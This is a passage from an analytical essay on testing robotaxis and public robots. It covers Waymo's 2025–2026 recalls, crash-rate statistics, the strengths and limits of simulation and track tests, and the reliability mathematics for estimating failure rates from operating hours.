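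Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV will lift its ban only once Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (CBS News). Freeway service is roughly back to where it was before 2024.

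### Floods, a power cut and a police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended filing that described the final one. The chronology in the recall starts on 20 April, although Traffic Technology Today reports that people had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water on 4 April. The pause in Georgia and Texas that May showed that the first limits were too loose.

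In December 2025, a fire cut power in San Francisco, and robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. One emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. One car stalling at a dark traffic light on a closed track would have looked harmless, because the damage came from many cars stalling at once. A better rule for dark traffic lights would help with the next power cut but not with other events that stop many cars at once. For those, the company needs spare remote assistants, tow crews and a way to clear the streets.

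The recall for hand signals, 26E087, goes back to a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). The Waymo had dropped an instruction that still applied. Robox made the opposite mistake at Expo.02, where it drove into things because its software kept relying on an old laser scan. Waymo sent out updates from mid-September and completed them on 6 November (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*), so the public learned of the defect from the recall only after the repair was finished.

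| Failure | First event in Waymo's account | Repair on every car | Days between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | More violations; recall query in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on service only | – | Service paused in two states in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | Eleven more incursions by 9 November 2026 |
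| Hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | Too early to judge |

The table shows a mixed record for Waymo. In the freeway and flood cases, it limited service within about a day of the events that alarmed it, and fifty-six days is quick for finding and correcting an interaction between two parts of a large program. Waymo was weaker at checking whether its repairs worked. In the school bus and freeway cases, it lifted the limits or declared success once it had installed the update, and outsiders supplied much of the evidence that the update was not enough.

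### Why the same failures came back

In most of these cases the car's sensors detected what mattered, but the software gave it too little weight. The car detected the school bus but moved to get out of other vehicles' way. It detected the flood water but only slowed down. In some of the freeway cases it prioritized other hazards over the cones. Waymo therefore repaired the school bus and freeway faults by changing the software's priorities. Staying still for a school bus now ranks above getting out of another vehicle's way, and construction zones get more weight relative to other freeway hazards.

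Repairs like these deal with one conflict at a time. If the software had to weigh 20 considerations, there would be 190 possible pairs to rank (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the right order might depend on speed, weather and who else is nearby. Much of real driving software is learned from data rather than written as a list of ranked rules, which makes the problem harder because engineers cannot inspect a list to find the pairs in the wrong order. They have to wait until one causes a problem on the road.

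Making a car stop whenever anything is doubtful causes problems too. The shuttles in Utah and Columbus largely did this, and their passengers slid off their seats. The stalled cars in San Francisco were also doing it. A car that stops in a live freeway lane because it sees a few stray cones may be in more danger than one that drives on. Engineers therefore have to correct a priority without overcorrecting it, and they can only find out whether they have by watching the cars in many ordinary situations as well as the one where the car failed.

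One fault can also hide another. While the August release was causing most of the school bus violations, other causes were hard to see in the data. Once Waymo had removed that fault, the remaining violations stood out, including those caused by the older problem and the wrong answer from Michigan. Something similar may have happened on the freeways after the April measures. On this reading, the return of a failure is partly progress, since each round exposes the next cause. This is a reasonable defence of learning from exposure, but it does little to justify announcing after each round that the problem is solved, because the regulator and the schools rely on that announcement when deciding what to ask for.

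### Crash rates beside the failures

Waymo's overall safety record is good compared with that of human drivers. In 2026 it reported that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. Its December 2025 figures, for the cities where it operates, were 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer.

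Waymo divides the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles its cars have driven and compares that rate with a benchmark for human drivers. News reports tend to quote only the percentage difference, but the mileage matters as much. NHTSA put the total above 100 million miles by July 2025, with the cars driving two million more each week. At that pace the total would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and it is probably higher because the fleet has grown.

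Such a percentage is uncertain when it is based on only a few crashes, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles on comparable streets, and a robotaxi fleet has 2 in the same distance. The reduction is 90%, but one crash fewer would make it 95% and one more would make it 85%. A standard statistical calculation gives a range of about 0.2 to 7 crashes per 100 million miles for the fleet's true rate, so the true reduction could be as low as 64% or as high as 99%. Even the low end is a large improvement, but the rise in Waymo's figure from 91% to 95% is not by itself evidence that the cars have become safer.

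The human benchmark is the other weak point. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report nearly all of theirs, so the comparison is fairer for serious crashes. The human miles also have to come from similar streets at similar hours. Including quiet suburbs in the benchmark would make a downtown robotaxi look worse than it is, and including drunk drivers at night sets an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable. These choices may affect the size of the 95% reduction, but no reasonable choice seems likely to turn a reduction that large into an increase.

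The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crashes per million miles were falling. The rate is the right measure for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, but residents who aren't making that choice are affected by the total. The total for all vehicles may still go down if robotaxis replace worse drivers.

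The crash rate barely reflects the failures in this section. Waymo's earlier recalls concerned cars that could hit things. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* dates from 2024, and its *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, which covered 1,212 vehicles, followed a year later. The school bus and closed-lane recalls involve dozens of dangerous manoeuvres and no collisions, so removing all of those manoeuvres from the record would not change the crash rate. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits no one, whether software or a human is driving, so the failure would affect the rate only when a child stepped out at the wrong moment.

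A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in the driving they mostly do, but little evidence of how they handle school buses or roadworks. Freeway trips have been open to the public for only about a year, with interruptions, so most of the miles used to calculate that rate were driven on city streets. To judge whether the cars are safe around road crews, the DMV needs to know how many closed lanes they have encountered, how many they entered, and how often human drivers enter them. It could then set a rate of entering closed lanes that the cars must meet, with specialists behind the wheel, before any driverless car goes back on a freeway.

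## Why controlled tests missed these failures, and what they catch better

Rushed testing explains some of the failures robots had in public. Robox, for example, had only two days of testing in its hall. But Waymo tested its cars on freeways for a long time before selling trips there, and they still drove into closed lanes.

### Six ways past a test

A test includes only the conditions people put into it, and engineers tend to choose those conditions based on the design. Navya's shuttle was programmed to stop short of obstacles, so the obvious test was to put an obstacle in its way. In Las Vegas, the obstacle was a truck that kept moving toward the shuttle after the shuttle had stopped.

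People also change their behaviour once they know what a robot does. Volunteers usually meet it only once, so they have little chance to invent games such as blocking it, as Robox's visitors did.

Other faults appear only with long running, heat or wear. A short test starts with a cool machine and fresh batteries, and engineers restart the software whenever they change something, which clears any problems that have built up slowly. Robox's laser scanners began to fail in the fifth week, in a hot hall.

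Two features can each pass their own tests and still combine badly, as Waymo's courtesy rule and its new prediction method did around school buses.

Large fleets encounter rare events sooner because they drive more miles. They can also cause problems that a few test cars cannot, as Waymo's fleet did during a power outage in San Francisco.

Vehicle tests also tend to leave out the organisation around the vehicle. When a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked for help, a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. In a test, the person playing the assistant would probably be an engineer who already knew the scene. *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), an article on robots that assist people, argues that better design will never eliminate unexpected failures, partly because bystanders and service staff can cause them. These people can also resolve failures, and a city can rehearse how they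 do so. Austin trains its emergency crews to deal with stalled driverless cars. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in March 2026, a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Were the tests simply poor?

Now that we know about these failures, an engineer could stage most of them in an afternoon. Unplugging a scanner would have exposed Robox's frozen scan, and backing a truck towards a stopped shuttle would have shown that the shuttle stays where it is. Long before 2002, engineers were already testing machines by running them for days to see what broke and by disabling parts on purpose.

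The number of possible situations is a weaker excuse for missing these failures than it seems. Suppose a street scene has 12 features, such as the weather, the light and the vehicle ahead, and each can take four values. That makes about 16.8 million scenes (4¹²), and testing each for one minute would take 32 years. But if a fault appears whenever two particular values occur together, engineers can find it with a few dozen scenes, chosen so that every pair of values occurs at least once. A critic can fairly say that the company left the public to do testing it chose not to pay for.

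Ordinary software offers some support for this view. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined 119 faults that users reported in five desktop and web applications. Only two depended on conditions the developers could not have created, because other software had changed after the release. Most of the failures were also simple to repeat. Even among the faults the researchers considered hardest to find, 54 of the 70 whose steps they could reconstruct took three user actions or fewer.

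Yet Gazzola and colleagues classed 83 of the 119 faults, or 70%, as inherently hard to find before release. In the office program OpenOffice, for example, text in brackets disappeared when a user changed a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics. Anyone can reproduce this in a few clicks, but a tester who didn't know the fault existed would have had to pick that font, style and punctuation mark out of millions of combinations. So the fact that a failure is easy to reproduce is little evidence that the developers should have found it.

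A fairer question is whether a competent team, with the knowledge and methods of the time, would have listed the condition. By that standard, few of the faults even within the 70% figure were real surprises. Only 10 to 20% of the faults came from conditions that the developers had no information about. That leaves roughly half of the 119 in the category of too many combinations, where developers could have listed the individual conditions but not tested every combination. The researchers assigned the categories by judgement, sometimes without seeing a specification, and office programs do not operate among crowds, so these proportions may not hold for robots.

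For robots, published evidence points more strongly to conditions that testers left out. Ordinary bugs caused 83% of Robox's critical failures. Liang and colleagues, who have 42 years of combined experience putting robots in public places, write that some of their failures were inevitable, but that they would have had far fewer if they had known what their own teammates already knew. Journals seldom reward accounts of what went wrong, and *Expect the Unexpected* adds that robot companies seem to care more about appearing perfect than about sharing what they learn. Teams therefore repeat failures that others have already had.

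Large companies also seem to leave gaps in their testing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. These obstacles are familiar to anyone who has used a private car park, and could have been listed in advance. But the filing gives no cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo never tested chains or tested some and missed the kinds that its cars later hit.

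Only a minority of the published failures, such as Robox's blocking game, would have been missing from any reasonable list of things to test. This sample is biased, however, because failures caught in testing never reach the public, and companies rarely write about them. The published cases show which kinds of failure get past testing, but not what share of all failures testing stops.

The hindsight objection does not refute the weak claim, since exposure did find these failures. But it seriously undermines the middle claim, because where a cheap test would have revealed the fault, the developer could have spared the public its effects.

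### What engineers can do only under control

Engineers shouldn't wait for a child to run out from behind a school bus on a real street to see what a robotaxi does. On a closed track, they can pull a dummy across the road as often as they like. They can also simulate rare conditions. A fleet may meet deep flood water a few times a year, but a simulator can run thousands of variations in water depth, light and car speed in a night. The results are only as good as the simulator's model of water and of how water looks to the car's sensors.

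Controlled tests also let engineers repeat a scene while changing one thing, but the repetition is not exact. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* explains that a robot can pass a test once and fail it the next time in the same virtual world and on the same mission, because neither the robot's software nor the simulator runs identically each time. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a collection of real robot bugs for testing automated repair, reports that about 40% of verdicts flip between runs because of small differences in timing.

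Suppose a faulty program fails a scene 60% of the time. If a repair does nothing, the program will still pass a single run 40% of the time, but it will pass six runs in a row only about 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). Engineers can easily run the scene six times in a simulator, but they cannot repeat the same lane closure in the same traffic six times on a public road.

Even a consistent pass may mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. *RoboBugBench* tested its automatic checks with fake repairs, and the checks accepted some of them.

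Comparing two versions of a program is also hard to do in public, because the versions never run in the same situations. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, compared two experimental obstacle-avoidance programs on ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics to inspect industrial sites. They began with five simple layouts, such as two boxes two metres apart, and had the simulated robot walk past them. A search program then moved, turned and resized the obstacles to find layouts that brought the robot closer to hitting something. This produced 429 test scenes.

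The older program completed 40.3% of the scenes. In another 42.2%, a safety function stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. The older program handled wide gaps well but struggled with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. The newer program completed 71.2% of the same scenes, and safety stops fell to 7.7%.

This comparison favours the newer program, because the search had shaped the scenes to defeat the older one. The researchers therefore ran the search again against the newer program, which completed 68.3% of the 422 resulting scenes. With each program tested on scenes designed to defeat it, the gap was still 28 percentage points, so the improvement was real, at least in simulation.

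### How well simulation and track results match the field

ANYbotics then used the method for six months on software it was developing. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and one had never seen a failure that the method had not already produced. Yet during the same period, field tests of the company's current release found two new types of failure, whose details the company keeps confidential. The simulated obstacles were plain shapes that stood still, and the engineers asked for moving obstacles, irregular ones and more realistic sensor noise. The method therefore provides good evidence about how the robot handles narrow gaps, but almost none about how it handles people walking through them.

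In *The virtual lands of Oz*, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues ran the software of Oz, a robot that weeds vegetable fields, through virtual crop fields and compared the results with the manufacturer's tests in real ones. Although the simulated physics was crude, the simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures. It also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed, according to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary from LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where some of the researchers work. But the simulation produced some failures that would not happen to a real robot, and engineers have to spend time ruling those out.

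The same laboratory looked back at 33 bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough ground. Only one needed a high-fidelity simulation to appear, because it involved mechanical vibration. These results are evidence against the idea that robots' software bugs appear only in the real world. But Mana and Oz worked on open ground, away from crowds, so neither study covers how people react to robots, which is probably where simulation is weakest.

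Track tests are harder to check, because few robots have enough recorded crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when it is about to hit something, has both track ratings and millions of crash records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a track test for it in 2013, at up to 25 mph. The institute later found that this test represented only a small fraction of the rear-end crashes the systems were meant to prevent. Crash records showed that the systems also worked at higher speeds, but the track test could not show which ones worked well there.

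IIHS introduced a tougher front crash prevention test in 2024. Only three of the first ten small SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating, but 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had done so by February 2025 (IIHS, *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, 2025). Manufacturers evidently improve what the track test measures. In the largest set of field data, which covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by up to 52% in newer models (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the data cannot yet show how much the tougher test has helped on the road.

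Track and road results differ more for pedestrian braking. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* found that cars with pedestrian braking had injury crash rates 30% lower than cars without it, but it found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. A good rating from a daytime test would not warn a buyer that the system may not help in the dark, but a tester who knew the crash figures would know to test in the dark too.

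### Turning field events into tests

Controlled tests and public exposure work best together when engineers turn what happens in the field into tests. The simplest way is to play a car's recorded sensor data through new software and see whether its decisions change. But the other road users in the recording can't react to those changes. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, the recorded car behind will drive straight through the braking car. To find out what would have happened, engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator and guess how the other road users would have reacted.

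ANYbotics rebuilt its two new field failures this way, as starting layouts from which the search program could generate many variations. The variations matter because a repair that works for only one arrangement of boxes may fail when the boxes move half a metre. Engineers rated this use of the method 4.4 out of 5 on average for checking a solution, but 3.3 for finding the root cause. Three of the eight engineers thought turning a real event into a simulated one took a lot of effort.

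The lower score for finding causes makes sense, because whoever builds the copy includes what they believe mattered, and if they are wrong, the real cause may be missing. Waymo's session with Austin's school buses in December 2025 may have had this problem. Waymo told The Independent that it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which would help a car that fails to recognise a bus's signals. But by Waymo's account, the faulty release made cars drive on past buses they had already stopped for, because the software calculated that the cars were in the way, and that is hard to reproduce in an orderly car park.

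The session may still have been useful, since other cars had not stopped at all. Austin counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and its police had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune. The two counts may measure slightly different things, but they suggest that violations had become much rarer by late winter. Nobody outside Waymo can say how much of that drop came from the car park session.

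Engineers can check whether a copy of the street scene is complete by first running the old, faulty software in it. If the old version passes, the copy lacks something that caused the failure, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fault is fixed. Because results vary between runs, the old version needs several attempts, and it should fail about as often as it did on the street. For a failure that happens once in a thousand encounters, this check could take thousands of simulated runs, and engineers may have to make the scene harder so that the fault appears more often.

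Once a copy reproduces the failure, it can become a permanent test that every later version has to pass. All eight engineers at ANYbotics chose this kind of regression testing as a valuable use of the method. It would probably have caught the logging fault that returned to TritonBot after a software update. But tests built from old failures do not protect against new ones, and a team whose robot passes them all may become too confident.

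### People in the laboratory and in the hallway

Researchers who study people with robots face the same choice, and most still choose the laboratory. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a review of research on robots that use language models, counts 58 papers with laboratory experiments and 17 with field deployments. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), five researchers all called field studies necessary, but also described how hard it was to find a suitable site, recruit the right people and keep the hardware working.

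*RFM-HRI* (2026) staged failures of a robotic crash cart, which holds emergency medical supplies, in a hospital and again in a laboratory. The laboratory allowed the researchers to recruit more people, but those people were not clinicians, and the cart held substitutes for the real supplies. The task was the same, but a nurse who needs an item in an emergency will probably be less patient with a drawer that fails to open than a volunteer will.

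In public, people also react to the reasons for a robot's presence. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) had hidden operators steer two wheeled rubbish bins in a Manhattan plaza, and analysed 274 encounters. People responded both to the bins and to the idea of robot bins and what it might mean for the city. They said that knowing more about the project would change how they treated the bins. Volunteers in a laboratory already know who brought the robot and roughly why. The operators had video from an earlier study to guide them but still had to improvise.

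In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary features of private homes, such as changing light, pets, visitors and walking aids, affect how people use robots, often in ways that researchers had not expected from laboratory work.

Some laboratory findings hold up in public. Laboratory studies had found that people reliably react when a robot makes a mistake, which would let a robot detect its own errors by watching faces and listening. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, tested whether people also react this way in public, using a robot arm that made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks with no researcher beside it. They programmed it to make four kinds of mistake at random, such as forgetting the cup. The 49 customers saw 43 errors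 and visibly reacted to 42 of them, which is close to the laboratory findings.

People's reactions were harder to read than in the laboratory. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but in 62% of the visits they also smiled when nothing was going wrong. They leaned in to look at 47% of the errors, and in 41% of the visits they did so when nothing was going wrong. The comparison is rough because one set of percentages counts errors and the other counts visits, but a robot that treated a smile as a sign of trouble would often raise false alarms. Stepping in to help was a far better sign, since people did it for 44% of the errors and never otherwise.

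Customers in groups said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for customers on their own. Much laboratory work tests one person at a time, so it would have missed most of these comments.

Stiber and colleagues programmed a robot arm to make certain mistakes in a public place, which gave them some of the control of a laboratory even though they did not choose the customers. The arm made nine types of error, at least five of which nobody had programmed. Some errors began when customers tried to help and did the wrong thing. The robot could not detect the help, and the customers did not realise that they had caused the problem.

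## How many hours it takes to find a failure or rule one out

The coffee-making robot's unprogrammed errors all showed up within about three weeks, but other faults can take months or years to appear. A short formula gives the chance that a trial of a given length will catch a fault.

### The chance of meeting a fault

Suppose a fault strikes at random, r times per operating hour on average. Divide a trial of T hours into n short slices. The chance that the fault strikes in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance that it misses every slice is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), which means e (about 2.718) to the power −rT. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore

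1 − exp(−rT)

For a fault that strikes once in 1,000 hours, r is 0.001, which gives these results:

| Length of trial | Comparable to | Chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | TritonBot's autumn of 2019 | 18% |
| 1,000 hours | | 63% |
| 1,686 hours | Robox's first three weeks | 81% |
| 3,000 hours | | 95% |
| 13,313 hours | All of Expo.02 | Over 99.99% |

A trial that lasts as long as the average time between occurrences of a fault will still miss the fault more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the trial must last three times that average.

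Several robots can share the hours if the fault is in software they all run. Ten robots at Expo.02 collected as many operating hours in a day as one would have collected in ten days. But running ten new machines for 100 hours each will not reveal that a part wears out after 800 hours.

The formula also assumes a steady failure rate. Robox's laser scanners failed in a hot hall, and no number of hours in a cool workshop would have produced that failure. Only hours in which the trigger can occur count towards T. When the trigger is a particular event, encounters are a better measure than hours.

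### What a clean record rules out

A robot that runs for T hours without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. The highest plausible rate, r, is the one at which a record with no failures would have only a 5% chance. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

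By the rule of three, 200 hours without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to one per 67 hours, and 2,000 hours with a rate of up to one per 667. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without one. If one failure occurs during that time, the total needed rises to about 470,000 hours, and with two failures it rises to about 630,000.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" in the classical sense means only that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what engineers believed before the trial, which they have to state as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates.

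The rule works for encounters too. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one school bus in 10,000, a robotaxi company needs 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. If its cars meet 2,000 school buses a week, that takes 15 school weeks, which is feasible, but somebody has to check all 30,000 encounters.

### The miles needed to show a low death rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the confidence wanted, the number of failure-free miles needed is

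n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

The rule of three also applies to rare failures. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. The table lists this result and the report's harder cases, all at 95% confidence.

| Miles needed to show that... | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
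|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate lies within 20% of a measured value equal to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the middle row is so high because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events counted. Measuring a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 events ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²), and at human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the last row gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

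In 2016 these distances looked out of reach, because Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of November 2026, Waymo's cars had probably driven at least 240 million miles, which is enough for every injury and crash figure in the table. That is also close to the 275 million needed for the fatality figure, but that requirement assumes nobody has died. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of who was to blame, so a fair count for robotaxis would include a death caused by another driver hitting a robotaxi.

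If robotaxis were only 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to show it, or more than a century at two million miles a week. A bigger difference takes far fewer miles to detect. If robotaxis really had one-fifth of the human death rate, 580 million miles would be enough for an 87% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is lower. Waymo could drive that far in a few years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", which was true for fleets of a hundred cars. A fleet of several thousand may be able to drive enough miles to show a lower death rate, provided that the cars are much safer than human drivers and that the miles are comparable with one another.

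### How quickly repairs reduce failures

So far the failure rate has stayed constant, but engineers repair faults as they find them. A common way to describe the resulting reliability growth is the curve

N(t) = a·t^b

where N(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours, and a and b are constants that engineers fit to the log. If b is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. If b is less than 1, they become rarer, and if it is more than 1, the robot is getting worse. The failure rate at hour t is the slope of the curve, which works out as b × N(t) ÷ t.

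Robox had about 1,196 critical failures by hour 1,686 and 4,086 by hour 13,313. Dividing one equation by the other removes a and gives

b = ln(4,086 ÷ 1,196) ÷ ln(13,313 ÷ 1,686) ≈ 0.59

The constant a is then about 14.4. At the end of the exhibition, the curve gives a rate of 0.59 × 4,086 ÷ 13,313 critical failures per hour, or one every 5.5 hours. The average over all five months, including the bad opening weeks, was one every 3.26 hours.

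With b at 0.59, doubling the operating hours cuts the failure rate by only about a quarter. To reach one critical failure per 100 hours, the robots would have needed about 16 million operating hours, which would take more than 500 years at the rate they accumulated hours at Expo.02.

The 500-year figure is unreliable. It comes from a curve with two constants fitted to two points, which always fits exactly and leaves no data to test it. The curve also matches the daily figures that Jensen and colleagues published poorly. On day 30, after roughly 2,500 hours, it gives 2.8 hours between critical failures, whereas their plot shows about 7 (possibly for a narrower class of failure). The curve also cannot show a rise in the failure rate, which happened in the last month. A proper fit would use the time of every failure and then test whether the earlier failures predict when the later ones occur.

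Continued testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe tests of a command and control system in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each one is harder to find and removing it improves reliability less. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

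Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually stops improving, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Engineers can also use a log to estimate the combined rate of all the failure modes that have never occurred. They count the modes that have occurred exactly once and divide by T. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

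A failure mode with rate r per hour stays unseen for T hours with probability exp(−rT), so on average it contributes r × exp(−rT) to the combined rate of unseen modes. The probability that it occurs exactly once is rT × exp(−rT), which is T times as large. This holds for every mode, whatever its rate, so the number of modes seen exactly once, divided by T, estimates the combined rate of unseen modes.

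Suppose a delivery robot's log for 2,000 hours contains 30 failure modes, 12 of which occurred only once. The unseen modes then have a combined rate of about 12 ÷ 2,000 per hour, so the operator should expect a new kind of failure roughly every 167 hours. If all 30 modes had occurred many times, the estimated rate would be close to zero.

The estimate works only if the software does not change during the count. If engineers repair each mode as soon as it appears, every mode will occur once and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are. An operator could count dangerous modes separately, but there may be too few for a useful estimate.

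### Why the tail may be heavy

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the vehicle-safety engineer Phil Koopman warns that real-world surprises may follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which a great many kinds of surprise, each very rare, together make up a large part of the risk. If so, it could be impossible to make a vehicle safe by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them.

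| | Robot with 10 common faults | Robot with 10,000 rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault strikes | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 1,000,000 hours |
| Failures at the start | One per 100 hours | One per 100 hours |
| Faults found and repaired in 3,000 hours | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| Failures afterwards | One per 2,000 hours | Still one per 100 hours |

Both robots start with the same mean time between failures (MTBF). The engineers of the robot with rare faults repair three times as many faults as the other team, but their robot's MTBF barely improves. They would need three million hours to get the improvement that the other team gets in 3,000.

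Counting the failure modes that occurred only once would have warned the teams. If neither team repaired anything, each of one robot's common faults would occur about three times in 3,000 hours, and only one or two of those faults would occur exactly once. Nearly all of the other robot's failures would be one-offs.

Koopman suggests generalising from an observed event to a whole class of unusual situations. If one repair covers a thousand of the rare faults, the second robot's prospects look much better. A vehicle can also request remote help with situations it cannot interpret. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero", but adds that the industry must get serious about how effective it is. The vehicle has to detect that it is in trouble, and the assistant has to give the right answer, which the assistant failed to do for the school bus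 in Austin.

Nobody yet knows how heavy the tail is for robotaxis. Human drivers meet rare surprises too, and Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its cars handle enough of them to do better than people on city streets. A heavy tail limits how far repairs can reduce the failure rate, but that limit may still be below the rate for human drivers.

### How fast exposure may grow

An operator whose robot has made n clean trips wants to know how many more it can risk. Suppose that the chance of failure on each trip is q, and that before the trial every value of q between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*. For a given q, the chance of n clean trips is (1 − q)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m clean trips is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing gives the chance that the next m trips are clean, given that the first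 n were:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trips, the chance that the next 100 are also clean is 1,001 ÷ 1,101, or 91%. The chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 1,001 ÷ 2,001, or about 50%.

An operator who wants a 95% chance of completing a stage without a failure can therefore add only about 5% to the total hours each time. Doubling the total would take about 14 such stages, and the chance of completing all of them without a failure is again about 50%. Small stages do not make the first failure less likely, but they let the operator stop and repair the fault while few machines have it.

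A uniform prior is pessimistic because it treats a robot that fails on half its trips as just as plausible as one that almost never fails. Engineers usually know more than that. Littlewood and Strigini examine how much this knowledge can contribute when the reliability target is extreme. Civil aviation rules required less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Observers with no prior knowledge of an aircraft would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, before they could give even odds of a billion more. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to hold that belief before the test begins.

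They also consider where such a strong belief could come from, and find each source too weak:

- A company's good record with its development method helps only a little. After ten successful projects out of ten, the formula above gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one succeeds, which is far from certainty.
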